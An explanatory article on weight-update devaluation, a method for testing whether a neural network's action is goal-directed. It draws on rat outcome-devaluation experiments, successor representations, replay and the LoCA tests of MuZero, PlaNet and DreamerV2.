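# Weight-update devaluation: retraining an outcome's value and testing the untrained actions that lead to it

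## What is weight-update devaluation, and what is it meant to show?

Weight-update devaluation tests why an artificial neural network takes a particular action. Experimenters first train the network to take an action that produces some outcome. They then train it further so that the outcome becomes worthless, leaving the action out of this training. Finally, they let the network take the action again, with no reward and no more learning. If the network now takes the action less often, it may have been taking it for the sake of the outcome. There are also less interesting explanations, and most of the difficulty of the method is in telling them apart.

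Weight-update devaluation comes from outcome devaluation, a procedure that animal psychologists have used for more than forty years. The rat version is simpler, and most of the reasoning behind it also applies to weight-update devaluation.

### The experiment with rats

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. One group then ate pellets and fell ill from an injection of lithium chloride. A second group also had both the pellets and the illness, but at separate times. Over several pairings, the first group came to eat fewer pellets. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it produced nothing, and the first group pressed it less than the second. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) also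 describes the procedure.

Every time these rats had pressed the lever, they had received food they liked or, during the test, no food. On the older view of learning, reward strengthens whatever response came before it. The lever response had the same history of reward in both groups, so that view predicts equal pressing. To produce the observed difference, a rat has to know that the lever produces pellets (the action-outcome link) and that pellets are now bad, and combine the two.

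This is also why the lever must deliver no pellets during the test. If it did, a rat with no idea what the lever produces would press, get a nasty pellet, and press less from then on. *Hierarchical Action Control* (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019) cites experiments in which this happens. After very long training, rats ignore the devaluation as long as no pellets come, but quickly cut their pressing once each press brings the devalued food. A rewarded test would therefore mix up what the rat already knew with what it learned during the test. Psychologists call the unrewarded version an extinction test because an action gradually dies out when it is no longer rewarded.

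A drawback of the extinction test is that the rat keeps learning during it, including that the lever has stopped working. Pressing falls in every group, and the gap between groups changes as it falls. Watson, O’Callaghan and colleagues (2022), in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, warn that a researcher's choice of how long a period to analyse can therefore bias the result.

Experimenters also need to check that the devaluation worked. If a rat still eats the devalued food eagerly, we would expect it to keep pressing for that food. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, the experimenters devalued a food by letting rats eat as much of it as they liked for an hour. They ran a ten-minute extinction test, then gave the rats both foods and weighed how much of each they ate.

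### Goal-directed and habitual action

*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) sets out the two conditions under which psychologists call an action goal-directed. The action must reflect knowledge of its outcome, and the animal must want that outcome when it chooses. Devaluation makes the animal want the outcome less without changing its knowledge of what the action leads to. A companion test changes that knowledge instead. The experimenter makes food equally available whether or not the animal presses a lever, and a goal-directed animal then presses less.

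A habitual action, by contrast, is triggered directly by the situation. The sight of the lever makes the rat press it, regardless of the pellet. In a devaluation experiment, as Bouton (2021) describes in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, the rat keeps pressing for a pellet that it would refuse if offered.

Long practice tends to turn goal-directed actions into habits, though how long depends heavily on the set-up. When rats could press freely throughout a session, Bouton's laboratory could produce a habit with about 360 rewarded presses. When a 30-second tone signalled that pressing might pay, the rats were still sensitive to devaluation after roughly 1,054. (In people the evidence for habits of this kind is shaky: de Wit and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to induce them and failed.)

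A drop in pressing during a devaluation test is more informative than continued pressing, which is a null result. Balleine and Dezfouli object to treating continued pressing as proof of habit. The animal may be confused, forgetful, or unable to combine its knowledge of the lever with its dislike of the food. Watson and colleagues add that many animal studies are too small to detect a modest drop.

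### Incentive learning

An animal may also keep pressing because, in some procedures, its actions do not change until it has met the outcome again in its new state. This possibility matters a good deal for networks. Dickinson and Dawson called the process incentive learning in papers of 1988 and 1989.

The clearest cases use a single bout of illness. Balleine and colleagues describe an experiment in which thirsty rats learned to press a lever for sucrose solution in one session and then received lithium chloride, either at once or after a delay. The rats injected at once pressed less the next time they saw the lever, but only if they had tasted the sucrose again in the meantime. If the illness had simply taught them that sucrose predicts sickness, they should have pressed less even without that second taste. Balleine and colleagues' explanation is that the illness leaves a latent association,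 which doesn't affect lever pressing until the rat drinks sucrose again, feels disgust, and so learns what sucrose is now worth to it.

Experiments with thirst show the same pattern. Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, trained thirsty rats to press for a flavoured solution, then let some of them drink their fill of water before an extinction test. Sated rats that had drunk the solution before training, on days when they were not thirsty, pressed 40% as much as in their last training session. Sated rats that had only ever drunk it while thirsty pressed 107% as much. Each group had only eight rats, and the 107% was not reliably different from the figures for rats that were still thirsty, but the drop to 40% was reliable.

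Robert Rescorla found that rats did not always need to taste the food again after the illness. He trained rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, then paired one of the foods with illness once. The rats performed the action that had earned that food less often, even without re-tasting it. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the result depended on the distance between action and food, because Rescorla's rats, unlike those in the earlier experiments, did not have to push open a flap to reach their reward. They trained rats on a sequence of two actions, with sucrose only after the second, and made them ill.

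- In the first experiment, which involved no re-tasting, the illness reduced the second action and left the first where it was.
- In the second, all the rats fell ill and half of them tasted the sucrose again. Re-tasting reduced the first action and made no difference to the second.

This is decent evidence that distance matters, although it doesn't show why. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Steven Byrnes compares the lever studies with an experiment by Robinson and Berridge in which rats changed their behavior without re-tasting the outcome. The rats had learned to avoid a metal stick that always appeared before a squirt of disgustingly salty water. Drugs then gave them a craving for salt that they had never had before, and the next time the stick appeared, they ran over and gnawed it. Byrnes proposes that such innate reactions work only for outcomes a few seconds away,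 so anything further off has to rely on learned value. Dickinson and colleagues (1995), in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, found that the size of the re-tasting effect also depended on how long the rats had trained.

Re-tasting is the closest procedure in the animal literature to training a network at the outcome. In both cases the learner encounters the outcome without performing the action, and something about the outcome's value changes. The results in rats are a reason not to assume that this change then affects every action that leads to the outcome. An action several steps away can continue as before even though the animal in some sense has all the information it would need to stop.

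### The same procedure with a network

A network's policy is the rule that sets how likely it is to take each available action in each situation. Reward is a number that scores how well an action or a whole episode turned out, and training by reward makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The weights are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, and the policy depends on them. Fine-tuning is further training of a network that has already learned something, usually on a narrower set of data. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, note that fine-tuning can use either examples of the desired behaviour or rewards.

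In one example, an agent is in a room with two doors. Going through the left door (action A) leads to outcome X, and going through the right door (action B) leads to outcome Y. Only one door is open on each trial, and the agent can go through it or stay put. The experiment has three phases.

1. Train the actions. X and Y both bring a reward of 1, and training continues until the agent reliably goes through whichever door is open.
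2. Retrain the value of X. The agent now starts each episode already at X, where the reward has dropped to 0 or below. The first room and its doors appear nowhere in the training data. With a language model, the data for this phase might instead be documents describing X as worthless.
3. Freeze the weights and test. The agent goes back to the first room, the original starting point, and each trial ends at the door, before X, Y or any reward appears.

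The agent must be returned to the starting point because the experimenter wants to know whether it avoids the door that leads to X. An agent that avoids X when standing next to it shows only that the second phase worked, much like the rat that leaves its pellets uneaten.

Freezing the weights gives the test an advantage over the rat version. A rat learns during its test, but a frozen network starts trial 1,000 with exactly the weights it had on trial 1, so the experimenter can run as many trials as the statistics require. Showing the outcome can still compromise the test because, as Schulz and Scheuber point out, a language model's behavior depends on its context (the text in front of it) as well as on its weights. If the record of earlier trials stays in that context and includes a disappointing encounter with X, the model can adjust during the test, which is the same flaw as in a rat's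 test with pellets. Each trial should therefore start with a new context that contains no record of earlier trials.

Weight-update devaluation puts the change in the outcome's value into the agent's weights and keeps it out of the input. Showing the agent the changed outcome in its input, or editing the goal stated in its instructions, leaves the weights as they were.

### What a fall in the action could mean

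If the agent goes through the left door less often after the second phase, there are at least four possible explanations.

- The change may be outcome-mediated. The network's learning from the first phase still links the left door to X, X has lost its value, and A has become rarer because of where it leads. This is the result the procedure is designed to detect, and the only one of the four that counts as evidence of goal-directed action.
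- The new training may have overwritten the action directly. The same weights take part in many different behaviours, so an adjustment made at X can lower the probability of A without any use of the link between them.
- The network may have forgotten. Training on new data that leaves out the old can wipe out earlier learning, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. The agent then fails to go through the left door for the same reason that a person out of practice fumbles a piano piece.
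- The new training may have spread, meaning that it changed behaviour well outside the situations it covered. An agent penalised at X might become reluctant to enter any room. (Strictly, an outcome-mediated change also reaches beyond the training data. The trouble comes from spread that has nothing to do with what A produces.)

Action B is there to help with this. *Habits as action sequences* (Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine, 2014) describes the same arrangement as typical of rat experiments. Rats learn two actions that earn different foods, one food is devalued, and the rats then choose between the actions with neither food delivered. Lopez and colleagues ran this design on 36 rats, using a lever and a chain that earned different solutions. Both solutions had come in the same box, so the box could not explain why the rats cut back on the action whose solution had lost its value rather than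 on the other. The link between each action and its own outcome must have been involved.

For the agent with two doors, the relevant measure is the selective drop, which is the fall in A minus the fall in B. If A falls from 90 trials in 100 to 40, and B falls from 90 to 75, the selective drop is 50 minus 15, or 35 trials in 100. General reluctance and evenly distributed forgetting would have lowered A and B by similar amounts, so they do not easily account for those 35 trials.

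Direct overwrite is harder to rule out because it can also be selective. If X's room has the same red walls as the corridor behind the left door, training the agent to dislike what it sees at X could make it avoid the left door in particular, even if it had never learned where that door leads. Comparing A with B will not reveal this, so the experiment needs further control conditions.

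## How can training on an outcome change an earlier action that was not retrained?

If the agent in the two-door experiment avoids the left door because of where it leads, something must have combined its old knowledge of the door with its new knowledge of X. Several algorithms from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward, can do this, but one very common algorithm can't.

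### The two doors in numbers

Suppose both doors are now open and Y is worth 0.6 instead of 1, so the agent has a reason to prefer the left door. Going through a door brings no reward. The agent collects its reward one step later, at X or Y, and the episode ends.

The value of an action is the total reward that an agent can expect after taking it, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor, γ, which is 0.9 here. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, write the value of action *a* in state *s* as

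Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

R(s, a) is the immediate reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and V(s′) is the value of being there. The sum is over all possible next states. The left door always leads to X, so action A is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Action B is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the agent goes left. The second phase cuts the reward at X to 0. By the formula, A should now be worth 0 and B still 0.54, so the agent should go right, but whether it does depends on how it determines its values.

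The simplest method is to store them. Q-learning, the standard example in Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), *Predictive representations*, keeps one number for each action in each state and corrects it after each experience:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R(s, a) + γ V(s′) − Q(s, a)]

Here V(s′) is the highest stored value among the actions available in the next state. The bracket is the prediction error, the gap between what the agent got (plus what it can now expect) and what it had predicted. The learning rate, α, is the fraction of that gap that each experience closes. With α at 0.5, the stored value of X falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, and after ten episodes it is about 0.001. The stored values at the door don't change, because the rule updates only the entry for the action the agent has just taken. A stays at 0.9, so the agent still goes left, as a rat acting out of habit would.

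Freezing the weights prevents the agent from correcting the mistake during the test. If it were still learning, a single trip to X would lower its value for A to 0.9 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.9) = 0.45, which is less than 0.54.

### Separating where an action leads from what it is worth

The successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, stores two things in place of one value. The first is how often the agent expects to visit each state in future, with later visits discounted. The second is the current reward in each state. *Reward Bases* (2024) contains a short derivation. Let **r** be the list of rewards in all states and **T** the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another under the agent's current policy. The value of every state is then

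V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …) r = M r

where I is the identity matrix, which stands for the state the agent is in now. All the information about where the agent goes is in M, and all the information about reward is in r. With a version of M that has a row for each action, the left door's entry for X is 0.9 (one certain visit, one step away) and its entry for Y is 0. Before devaluation, A is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.9. Training at X then changes one number, the reward for X, and A becomes 0.9 × 0 = 0. Nothing about the door had to change. Any other action with a positive entry for X would lose value at the same moment, however many steps away it was.

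Russek and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze, using a procedure much like the second phase of weight-update devaluation, except that it added value. The agent first wandered around the maze without reward. The experimenters then repeatedly placed it at one location and rewarded it there, so it never experienced a path leading to the reward. On the first test trial, an agent with a successor representation took the shortest path from the start. An agent with stored state values, even with one step of lookahead, had learned nothing about how to get there. In *Temporally Extended Successor Representations*, Sargent, Barry and colleagues (2022) found a related advantage. When they moved the reward in three gridworlds, agents with successor representations changed their policies over far fewer episodes than agents using Q-learning. But those agents kept learning in the whole maze after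 the move, so the result measures how fast they relearned and would not count as an extinction test.

A world model stores smaller pieces of knowledge, namely which state follows each action and how much reward comes with each step. The agent computes values from these when it has to choose. In the two-door room, it looks up where the left door leads (X), looks up the reward X now brings (0), and computes 0.9 × 0 = 0. An agent with a successor representation gets the same answer with one multiplication, while an agent with a world model has to chain together one prediction per step for every branch it considers.

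### Replay

An agent whose stored values control its behaviour can still choose the right action if it updates those values between real steps. Dyna, an architecture Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, does this by replaying experience. The agent might recall an action it once took, use its model to generate what would follow, and apply the ordinary Q-learning update as though this had just happened. It can also reuse a recorded step instead of generating one with the model.

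Suppose the agent has already learned that X is worth 0, and while still in the second phase it replays one memory of going through the left door and arriving at X. The update is

Q(A) = 0.9 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.9) = 0.45

so A is now below B, and the agent will go right at the test. A second replay takes A to 0.225. With a learning rate of 0.1 the agent would need five replays before it preferred the right door. The drop is outcome-mediated, because the replayed memory lowers A only by way of the fact that the left door leads to X.

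| Computation | What training at X changes | A after devaluation | B | When the agent works out the new value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values | the value of X | 0.9 | 0.54 | never, without another trip through the door |
| Successor representation | the reward for X | 0 | 0.54 | at the choice, with one multiplication |
| World model | the reward for X | 0 | 0.54 | at the choice, step by step |
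| Stored values with one replay | the value of X, then of A | 0.45 | 0.54 | during the second phase |

Replay has to happen at the right time and in a useful order. If the agent replays the door when X has fallen only halfway, to 0.5, A drops only to 0.675. Suppose a corridor is added between the left door and X, so that A starts at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the agent replays the door first and the corridor second, the corridor loses half its value and the door loses nothing, because the corridor's value had not yet fallen when the door was replayed. In the reverse order, the same two replays reduce the door's value to about 0.61. Carvalho and colleagues describe a model by Mattar and Daw (2018) that chooses which memories to replay by how much an update would improve the agent's choices and how soon the agent is likely to need it. After a surprise at a goal, this rule produces replay that runs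 backwards from the goal, which is the efficient order here.

Replaying raw recordings from the first phase is also risky, because a recording of X contains the old reward of 1 and teaches the agent that X is still good. A recording of the step through the door is harmless, because the reward on that step was 0 and still is. A model that generates the rewards avoids this problem once it has learned the new reward at X.

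### When the route changes instead of the reward

The agent with a successor representation and the agent with a world model behave identically in the basic devaluation test, but they behave differently when the experimenter changes where actions lead. In another of Russek and colleagues' simulations, an agent with a successor representation learned the shortest path to a reward. The experimenters then blocked the path and let the agent discover the barrier only from the square next to it. When the agent was returned to the start, it headed for the barrier, whereas an agent with a full world model would have taken the detour.

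This follows from how the agent learns M. After moving from *s* to *s*′, it adjusts the row for *s* towards a mark for *s* itself plus γ times the row for *s*′. Bumping into the barrier therefore corrects only the row for the neighbouring square. The rows for squares further back were built from the old version of that row, and they stay as they were until the agent walks the route again. The agent's stored long-run predictions about places become outdated in the same way as a Q-learner's stored long-run predictions about reward, and changing the learning rate or any other setting does not prevent this.

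Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested this difference in people in an experiment published in 2017. As Carvalho and colleagues describe it, participants first saw two sequences of pictures, 1 → 3 → 5, which ended with $10, and 2 → 4 → 6, which ended with $1. They then relearned only the second half of each sequence. In one condition the rewards were swapped, so that picture 5 now brought $1 and picture 6 brought $10. In the other the rewards stayed the same but the transitions were swapped, so that 3 led to 6 and 4 led to 5. Finally, participants chose between pictures 1 and 2, which had not appeared during relearning. In both conditions, picture 2 now led to the $10 reward.

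A participant relying on stored values should still value picture 1 at $10, ignoring the discount, and choose wrongly in both versions. One with a world model should choose correctly in both. A participant using a successor representation still expects picture 1 to lead to picture 5. If the rewards have swapped, picture 5 brings $1, so the participant correctly switches to picture 2. If the transitions have swapped, the participant still expects to reach picture 5 and its $10, and wrongly sticks with picture 1. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) notes that researchers had traditionally taken success at either version as a sign of model-based learning, which uses a world model.

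The analysis of the first experiment included 58 people, who each played 20 games, eight with changed rewards, eight with changed transitions and four with no change. Their preferences moved towards the better start in both kinds of changed game, but further when the rewards had changed. They barely moved in the unchanged games, so forgetting does not explain the result. In the second experiment, 88 people made choices while moving through the rooms of a castle. The odds of switching to the better first choice were about 2.2 times as high after changed rewards as after changed transitions.

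The castle experiment included a condition to test whether people just find new rewards easier to learn than new transitions. In this condition, a large reward appeared in a room that participants had had little reason to visit. Only a reward had changed, but this changed the best route, and a successor representation learned under the old habits would predict almost no visits to that room. People switched routes about as rarely as they did after changed transitions. The researchers concluded that people use a mixture of successor representation and world model, since someone relying on the successor representation alone should not have adapted to changed transitions at all.

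Carvalho and colleagues describe an alternative explanation for that partial success that doesn't require a world model. If a learner tracks which of its estimates tend to vary together, correcting the estimate for picture 3 also shifts the estimate for picture 1, because the two were linked during the first phase. Similarly, correcting one estimate in a network often changes others that depend on the same weights.

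The castle condition also suggests a way to tell the two computations apart with devaluation alone. Suppose the left door opens onto a hallway that leads to both X (worth 1) and Z (worth 0.8). The agent explores both early on and then settles on X. After the experimenter devalues X, an agent with a world model keeps going left, because it can still reach Z and values the left door at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648. An agent with a successor representation goes right for 0.54, because its representation contains hardly any visits to Z and so the value of the left door collapses. A careless experimenter would score the world-model agent as habitual because its left choices don't drop, even though it is the better informed of the two.

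### Working it out during training or at the test

An agent that avoids the left door at the test may have lowered A's value weeks earlier, during the devaluation training, or it may have worked out the answer during the test. *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making* (Gershman, Markman and Otto, 2014) investigated which of these two things people do.

Their participants were students who chose between two pictures on a black screen. One picture paid 2 cents and led to a green screen, and the other paid 1 cent and led to a blue screen. After 20 choices to learn where the pictures led and another 20 for money, nearly everyone preferred the 2-cent picture. They then made choices on the coloured screens only, and learned that the green screen paid 1 or 2 cents and the blue one 10 or 25. Back at the black screen, they made ten choices without seeing what they earned. This is the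 reverse of devaluation, since the experimenters made the less popular option look better and didn't change the preferred one. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the 1-cent picture before and after the training on the coloured screens. Some groups also had to count high-pitched tones, which occupies working memory.

| What the experiment varied | Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
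| Counting tones during 30 relearning trials | counting | 11% | 41% |
| | not counting | 12% | 56% |
| Counting tones during 50 relearning trials | counting | 10% | 54% |
| | not counting | 11% | 45% |
| A three-minute rest before the test, after relearning while counting | rest | 11% | 54% |
| | no rest | 12% | 40% |
| Counting tones at the test itself | counting | 12% | 46% |
| | not counting | 17% | 55% |
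| The same, with clearer instructions | counting | 8% | 48% |
| | not counting | 10% | 46% |

Distraction during relearning reduced the change, but either more trials or a three-minute rest with piano music offset this reduction. Distraction at the test made no detectable difference. These results are roughly what we would expect if people update their stored values by replay while relearning or resting, then simply use those values when they choose. A simulated Dyna agent with fewer replays in the distracted condition produced the same general pattern.

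The evidence is suggestive, but some of it is weak. The effects of distraction in the first experiment and of the rest period were only just statistically reliable. Distracted students also learned less about the coloured screens, picking the better picture there 70% of the time, compared with 84% for undistracted students. They may therefore have changed their first choice less because they had learned less that could affect it. But the distracted students who had 50 trials changed their first choice at least as much as their undistracted counterparts, despite learning the screens less well.

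The other difficulty is that the final choices paid only for the picture on the black screen, so someone planning correctly should have stayed with the 2-cent picture. The students who switched may have thought that the coloured screens still counted, but clearer instructions about this did not stop students from switching. Gershman and colleagues attribute the switching to stored values, because a stored value includes the benefit of the blue screen whether or not that benefit is still on offer. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out that some people planned with a mistaken understanding of the task.

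A brain-imaging study supports the replay account more directly. Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018), in *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, scanned 24 people playing a thief who searches buildings for money. Players learned a two-stage route, relearned the rewards at the second stage without revisiting the first, and then chose again from the beginning. During rest periods, the researchers looked for brain activity resembling the activity that a particular stage of the route had evoked. The stronger this evidence of replay, the more players later changed their first choice. This is a correlation, but it suggests that at least some of the updating happens before the test. The study also included blocks in which rewards fluctuated without any lasting change, because surprise alone might have changed people's choices.

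This kind of updating can be invisible in people's choices. In *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* (2022), people also rated the value of the shapes they had been choosing between. The ratings suggested that people had revised the value of the earlier option after each reward, but their choices showed no sign of this. In the standard two-stage task, choices look the same whether people revise values after a reward or compute them at the next decision.

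The same is true of a frozen network that stops going through the left door. This may not matter for the basic purpose of devaluation, since the drop is outcome-mediated either way, but it does affect what the agent will do next. Suppose that, after the devaluation training, the experimenter tells the agent that the left door now leads to Y. An agent that computes values from a world model when it chooses can use this information and go left again, but an agent that lowered the stored value of A through replay, and consults only that value, will keep avoiding the left door even though it no longer leads to the devalued outcome.

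### Networks without a value table

The agents described so far keep their values, predictions and rewards in separate tables. A policy network or a language model has no such tables, and what it has learned about doors and outcomes is spread across its weights. Those weights could in principle implement any of the four computations. Russek and colleagues point out that the table M can be stored in a single layer of connections from the current state to the predicted future states. *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods* (2025) uses the rows of M as input features and converts them into a value with another set of weights.

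Even a network organised this way may not behave like the table. In the tabular version, training at X changes only the reward for X, whereas ordinary network training adjusts every weight that contributed to the error. If the network in the two-door example adjusts both M and the rewards in very small steps until it values X at exactly 0, A ends at about 0.48, not 0, and B rises from 0.54 to about 0.65. A keeps about half its value because part of the correction changes the network's predictions of what follows X, which do not affect the doors' values. B rises because the network comes to treat X partly as the opposite of Y, so a higher reward for Y helps to lower the value of X. The agent still switches to the correct door, but checking that the network no longer values X does not tell the experimenter how large a drop in A to expect.

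The other routes depend on how the experimenter sets up the second phase. If the training data contain only X, replay occurs only if the experimenter adds it, by mixing in old experience or having the network generate its own. A network can use a world model with frozen weights, provided it has enough computation between seeing the doors and acting. A language model can do this in its written reasoning, where it can write that the left door leads to X, recall that X is worthless, and go right.

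Whether a network learns any of these arrangements probably depends on its first phase of training. If X is always worth 1 during that phase, an agent with stored values earns exactly as much reward as one with a world model, so training does not favour networks that represent what a door leads to separately from what it is worth. Some deep reinforcement-learning agents do fail to adjust an action when its outcome changes. If the rewards at X and Y often changed during the first phase, training would favour this separation, as long as the agent could learn about each change without going through the doors again.

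## Do reinforcement-learning agents change course when only the outcome is retrained?

Standard reinforcement-learning agents mostly do not change course when only the outcome is retrained. The closest test to weight-update devaluation that researchers have run on them is Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). In *The LoCA Regret*, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) modelled it on experiments with people and animals. Three well-known agents, MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2, fell short on the test even though each learns a world model. PlaNet and DreamerV2 later passed, after researchers changed how the agents store old experience.

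### The test

A LoCA environment has two places that give a reward, T1 and T2, usually at opposite ends. The agent can enter a small zone around T1 but can never leave it. Training has two phases.

1. The agent starts anywhere. Reaching T1 pays 4, reaching T2 pays 2, and everything else pays nothing. Training continues until the agent earns close to the maximum.
2. T1 now pays 1, while T2 still pays 2. The agent gets no signal that anything has changed. Every episode starts inside the zone around T1, so the agent can discover the new reward but sees nothing of the rest of the environment.

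The experimenters regularly pause training, freeze the weights and run the agent from starting points throughout the environment. If the agent can predict where its actions lead and has learned T1's new reward, it should head for T2 from almost everywhere outside the zone.

In the simplest LoCA environment, a grid of 25 by 4 squares, changing the reward at one place reverses the best route from most squares, but not all, because rewards are discounted. The discount factor γ is 0.97, so a reward loses half its value after about 23 steps. Before the change, T1 is therefore the better target unless it is at least 23 steps further away than T2. After the change, the same holds with T1 and T2 swapped.

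In devaluation terms, the outcome is reaching T1 and the tested action is heading there from outside the zone. Unlike an extinction test, a LoCA test lets the agent reach T1 and collect the reward. This doesn't compromise the test, because the agent can't learn from the reward while its weights are frozen.

A pass, in which the agent switches to T2, is stronger evidence than a fall in trips to T1, because a damaged agent might well stop going to T1 but would be unlikely to start going to T2 instead. The retraining doesn't teach the agent to avoid T1, either. T1 is the only reward within reach in the second phase, so the agent keeps practising going there, and if this practice carried over to the rest of the environment, it would make a pass less likely. However, LoCA has no control for generalization between nearby places. A network may treat places just outside the zone much like places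 inside it, so the lower value could spread outwards without the network using any knowledge of where its steps lead.

### MuZero

The 2020 version of the test had a third phase, in which the agent trained on the new rewards from all over the environment, and van Seijen and colleagues scored only this phase. They repeatedly paused training, started the agent roughly midway between T1 and T2, and recorded the fraction *f* of episodes in which it reached T2 in time. The score, which they call the LoCA regret, is

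regret = Σ (1 − f) × (training steps between tests)

An agent that misses T2 in every test for 2,000 training steps and then reaches it every time has a regret of 2,000, while one that had already worked out the new route in the second phase has a regret of 0.

On the grid, an agent that had a tabular world model and planned thoroughly scored exactly 0, while Q-learning scored 39,520. The planning agent still scored 0 when the experimenters cut its learning rate to a tenth, or made the environment look five times as large by adding an irrelevant variable, so slow learning alone does not cause failure.

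MuZero, which had set records on Atari games, chooses actions by searching ahead in a learned model. Van Seijen and colleagues tested it on Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered cart has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. T1 was the top of the hill and T2 was near-standstill in the valley. MuZero's regret ranged from 2,240 to 6,120 across the six settings with reported scores, and doubling the amount of search made little difference. The comparison agent, Sarsa(λ), had a regret of 7,300. Like Q-learning, Sarsa(λ) relies on stored action values and has no world model, but it also passes credit back to recent actions.

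So MuZero had not fully switched by the end of the second phase, but it is hard to say how close it came. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that the third phase lets the agent experience the route again, so any agent that learns quickly will recover quickly, with or without a world model. They dropped the graded score and used the version described above, in which an agent passes if it gets close to the best possible return in both of the first two phases and fails if it does so only in the first.

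### Having a world model is not enough

Wan and colleagues first ran three simple planners on the grid, with a quarter of all moves going in a random direction. Each planner stored its model in a table and revised the value of one square per time step. All three learned the original task about equally well, but only one passed.

The planner that passed predicted one step ahead and revised the value of a randomly chosen square each time, so it kept revising squares all over the grid during the second phase. It used what it had already learned about the layout and what it had just learned about T1.

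The next planner was identical, except that it revised only the square it was standing on. In the second phase it was always in the zone, so the values of all the squares outside it still reflected the old reward of 4. Wan and colleagues list this as their first failure mode, in which planning relies on stored values that the agent updates only where it currently is. The agent mostly moved back and forth and reached neither T1 nor T2, probably because it looked one step ahead when choosing. At the edge of the zone, this lookahead valued going in at 1 at most, while the squares outside still had high values, so the agent stayed among those. The pattern resembles that of the rats in the first section that fell ill and cut back on the action nearest the food but not on the one before it.

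The last planner revised random squares, but its model predicted two steps ahead. Where an agent will be in two steps depends on its second action, and the model had learned its predictions while the agent was heading for T1. After a first step towards T2, it would mostly predict a second step back towards T1, so the planner could not construct a route to T2. This is the second failure mode, in which the model's predictions depend on the old policy. The successor representation has the same weakness.

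Van Seijen and colleagues had already measured the cost of such models on the grid.

| How far ahead the model predicts | Regret when learning the new task from scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 42,980 | 1,680 |
| 2 steps | 40,250 | 24,870 |
| 5 steps | 34,510 | 34,770 |

Longer predictions helped the agent learn a single task but badly hurt its ability to revise what it had learned. Most agents are tuned to learn one task quickly, so they may well be poor at revising.

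MuZero seems to have a version of the first failure mode. Its search looks only a few steps ahead (five in the Atari version), but reaching T1 or T2 in Mountain Car takes 80 to 120 steps, so it relies on stored values for the rest. It trains those values on targets it computed and saved when it visited each state. When it replays an old experience from outside the zone, the saved target still reflects T1's old value of 4. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that MuZero's model also evaluates unseen policies poorly. In LoCA, heading for T2 is an unseen policy from most starting points.

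### Average return is a poor measure of a selective change

Wan and colleagues also ran Sarsa(λ) on the grid. In the second phase it earned a higher average return than either of the planners that failed, although it had not adapted. It still went to T1, where it collected a reward of 1, while the two planners wandered and mostly collected 0.

Ranking the agents by return would suggest that the agent without a world model had coped best. Counting trips to T1 would also be misleading, because the two failed planners had stopped going straight there and would look sensitive to devaluation. Both measures are needed here. The agent should go to T1 less and to T2 more, which the experimenter can see only by recording where each episode ends. The pass mark in the 2022 test avoids the problem, since no agent can get close to the best possible return without going to T2, but it doesn't show what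 a failing agent is doing.

### PlaNet and DreamerV2

PlaNet and DreamerV2 use neural networks to learn world models from images. PlaNet plans when it acts, by trying out many sequences of actions in its model. DreamerV2 uses its model during training to generate imagined experience, from which it trains a policy network that acts at the test without planning. PlaNet could therefore compute the new value of a route during the test, while DreamerV2 must do so beforehand.

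Wan and colleagues tested both agents on a version of Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm has to move its tip onto a target and keep it there. They put two targets in opposite corners, with a no-exit zone around one of them. Both agents train their models on random samples from a large store of past experience. In one condition the experimenters left this store alone, and in the other they cleared it at the start of each phase and refilled it with 50 episodes of random movement.

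Both agents failed in both conditions. To find out why, the researchers mapped the reward each agent's model predicted for every position of the arm.

- When the agent kept its store, the model overestimated the reward at T1, and it was still doing so at the end of the third phase. The store was full of old visits to T1 that had paid 4. This is the third failure mode, interference from stale experience.
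- When the experimenters cleared the store, the model predicted the new reward at T1 correctly, but its predictions for everywhere else were completely wrong. All the new data came from inside the zone, and training on it had wiped out what the network knew about T2. This is the fourth failure mode, catastrophic forgetting.

In a later experiment with DreamerV2 and a large store of samples, the predicted reward at T1 was about 2.5, where the true reward was 1. A network that minimises squared error tends towards the average of the rewards it trains on. Old samples from T1 have a reward of 4 and new ones have a reward of 1, so if a share *p* of them are old, the average is 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. An even mixture of old and new samples would therefore produce a prediction of 2.5. Since the reward at T2 is 2, an agent acting on this prediction should keep going to T1. It would switch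 to T2 only once fewer than a third of its samples from T1 were old.

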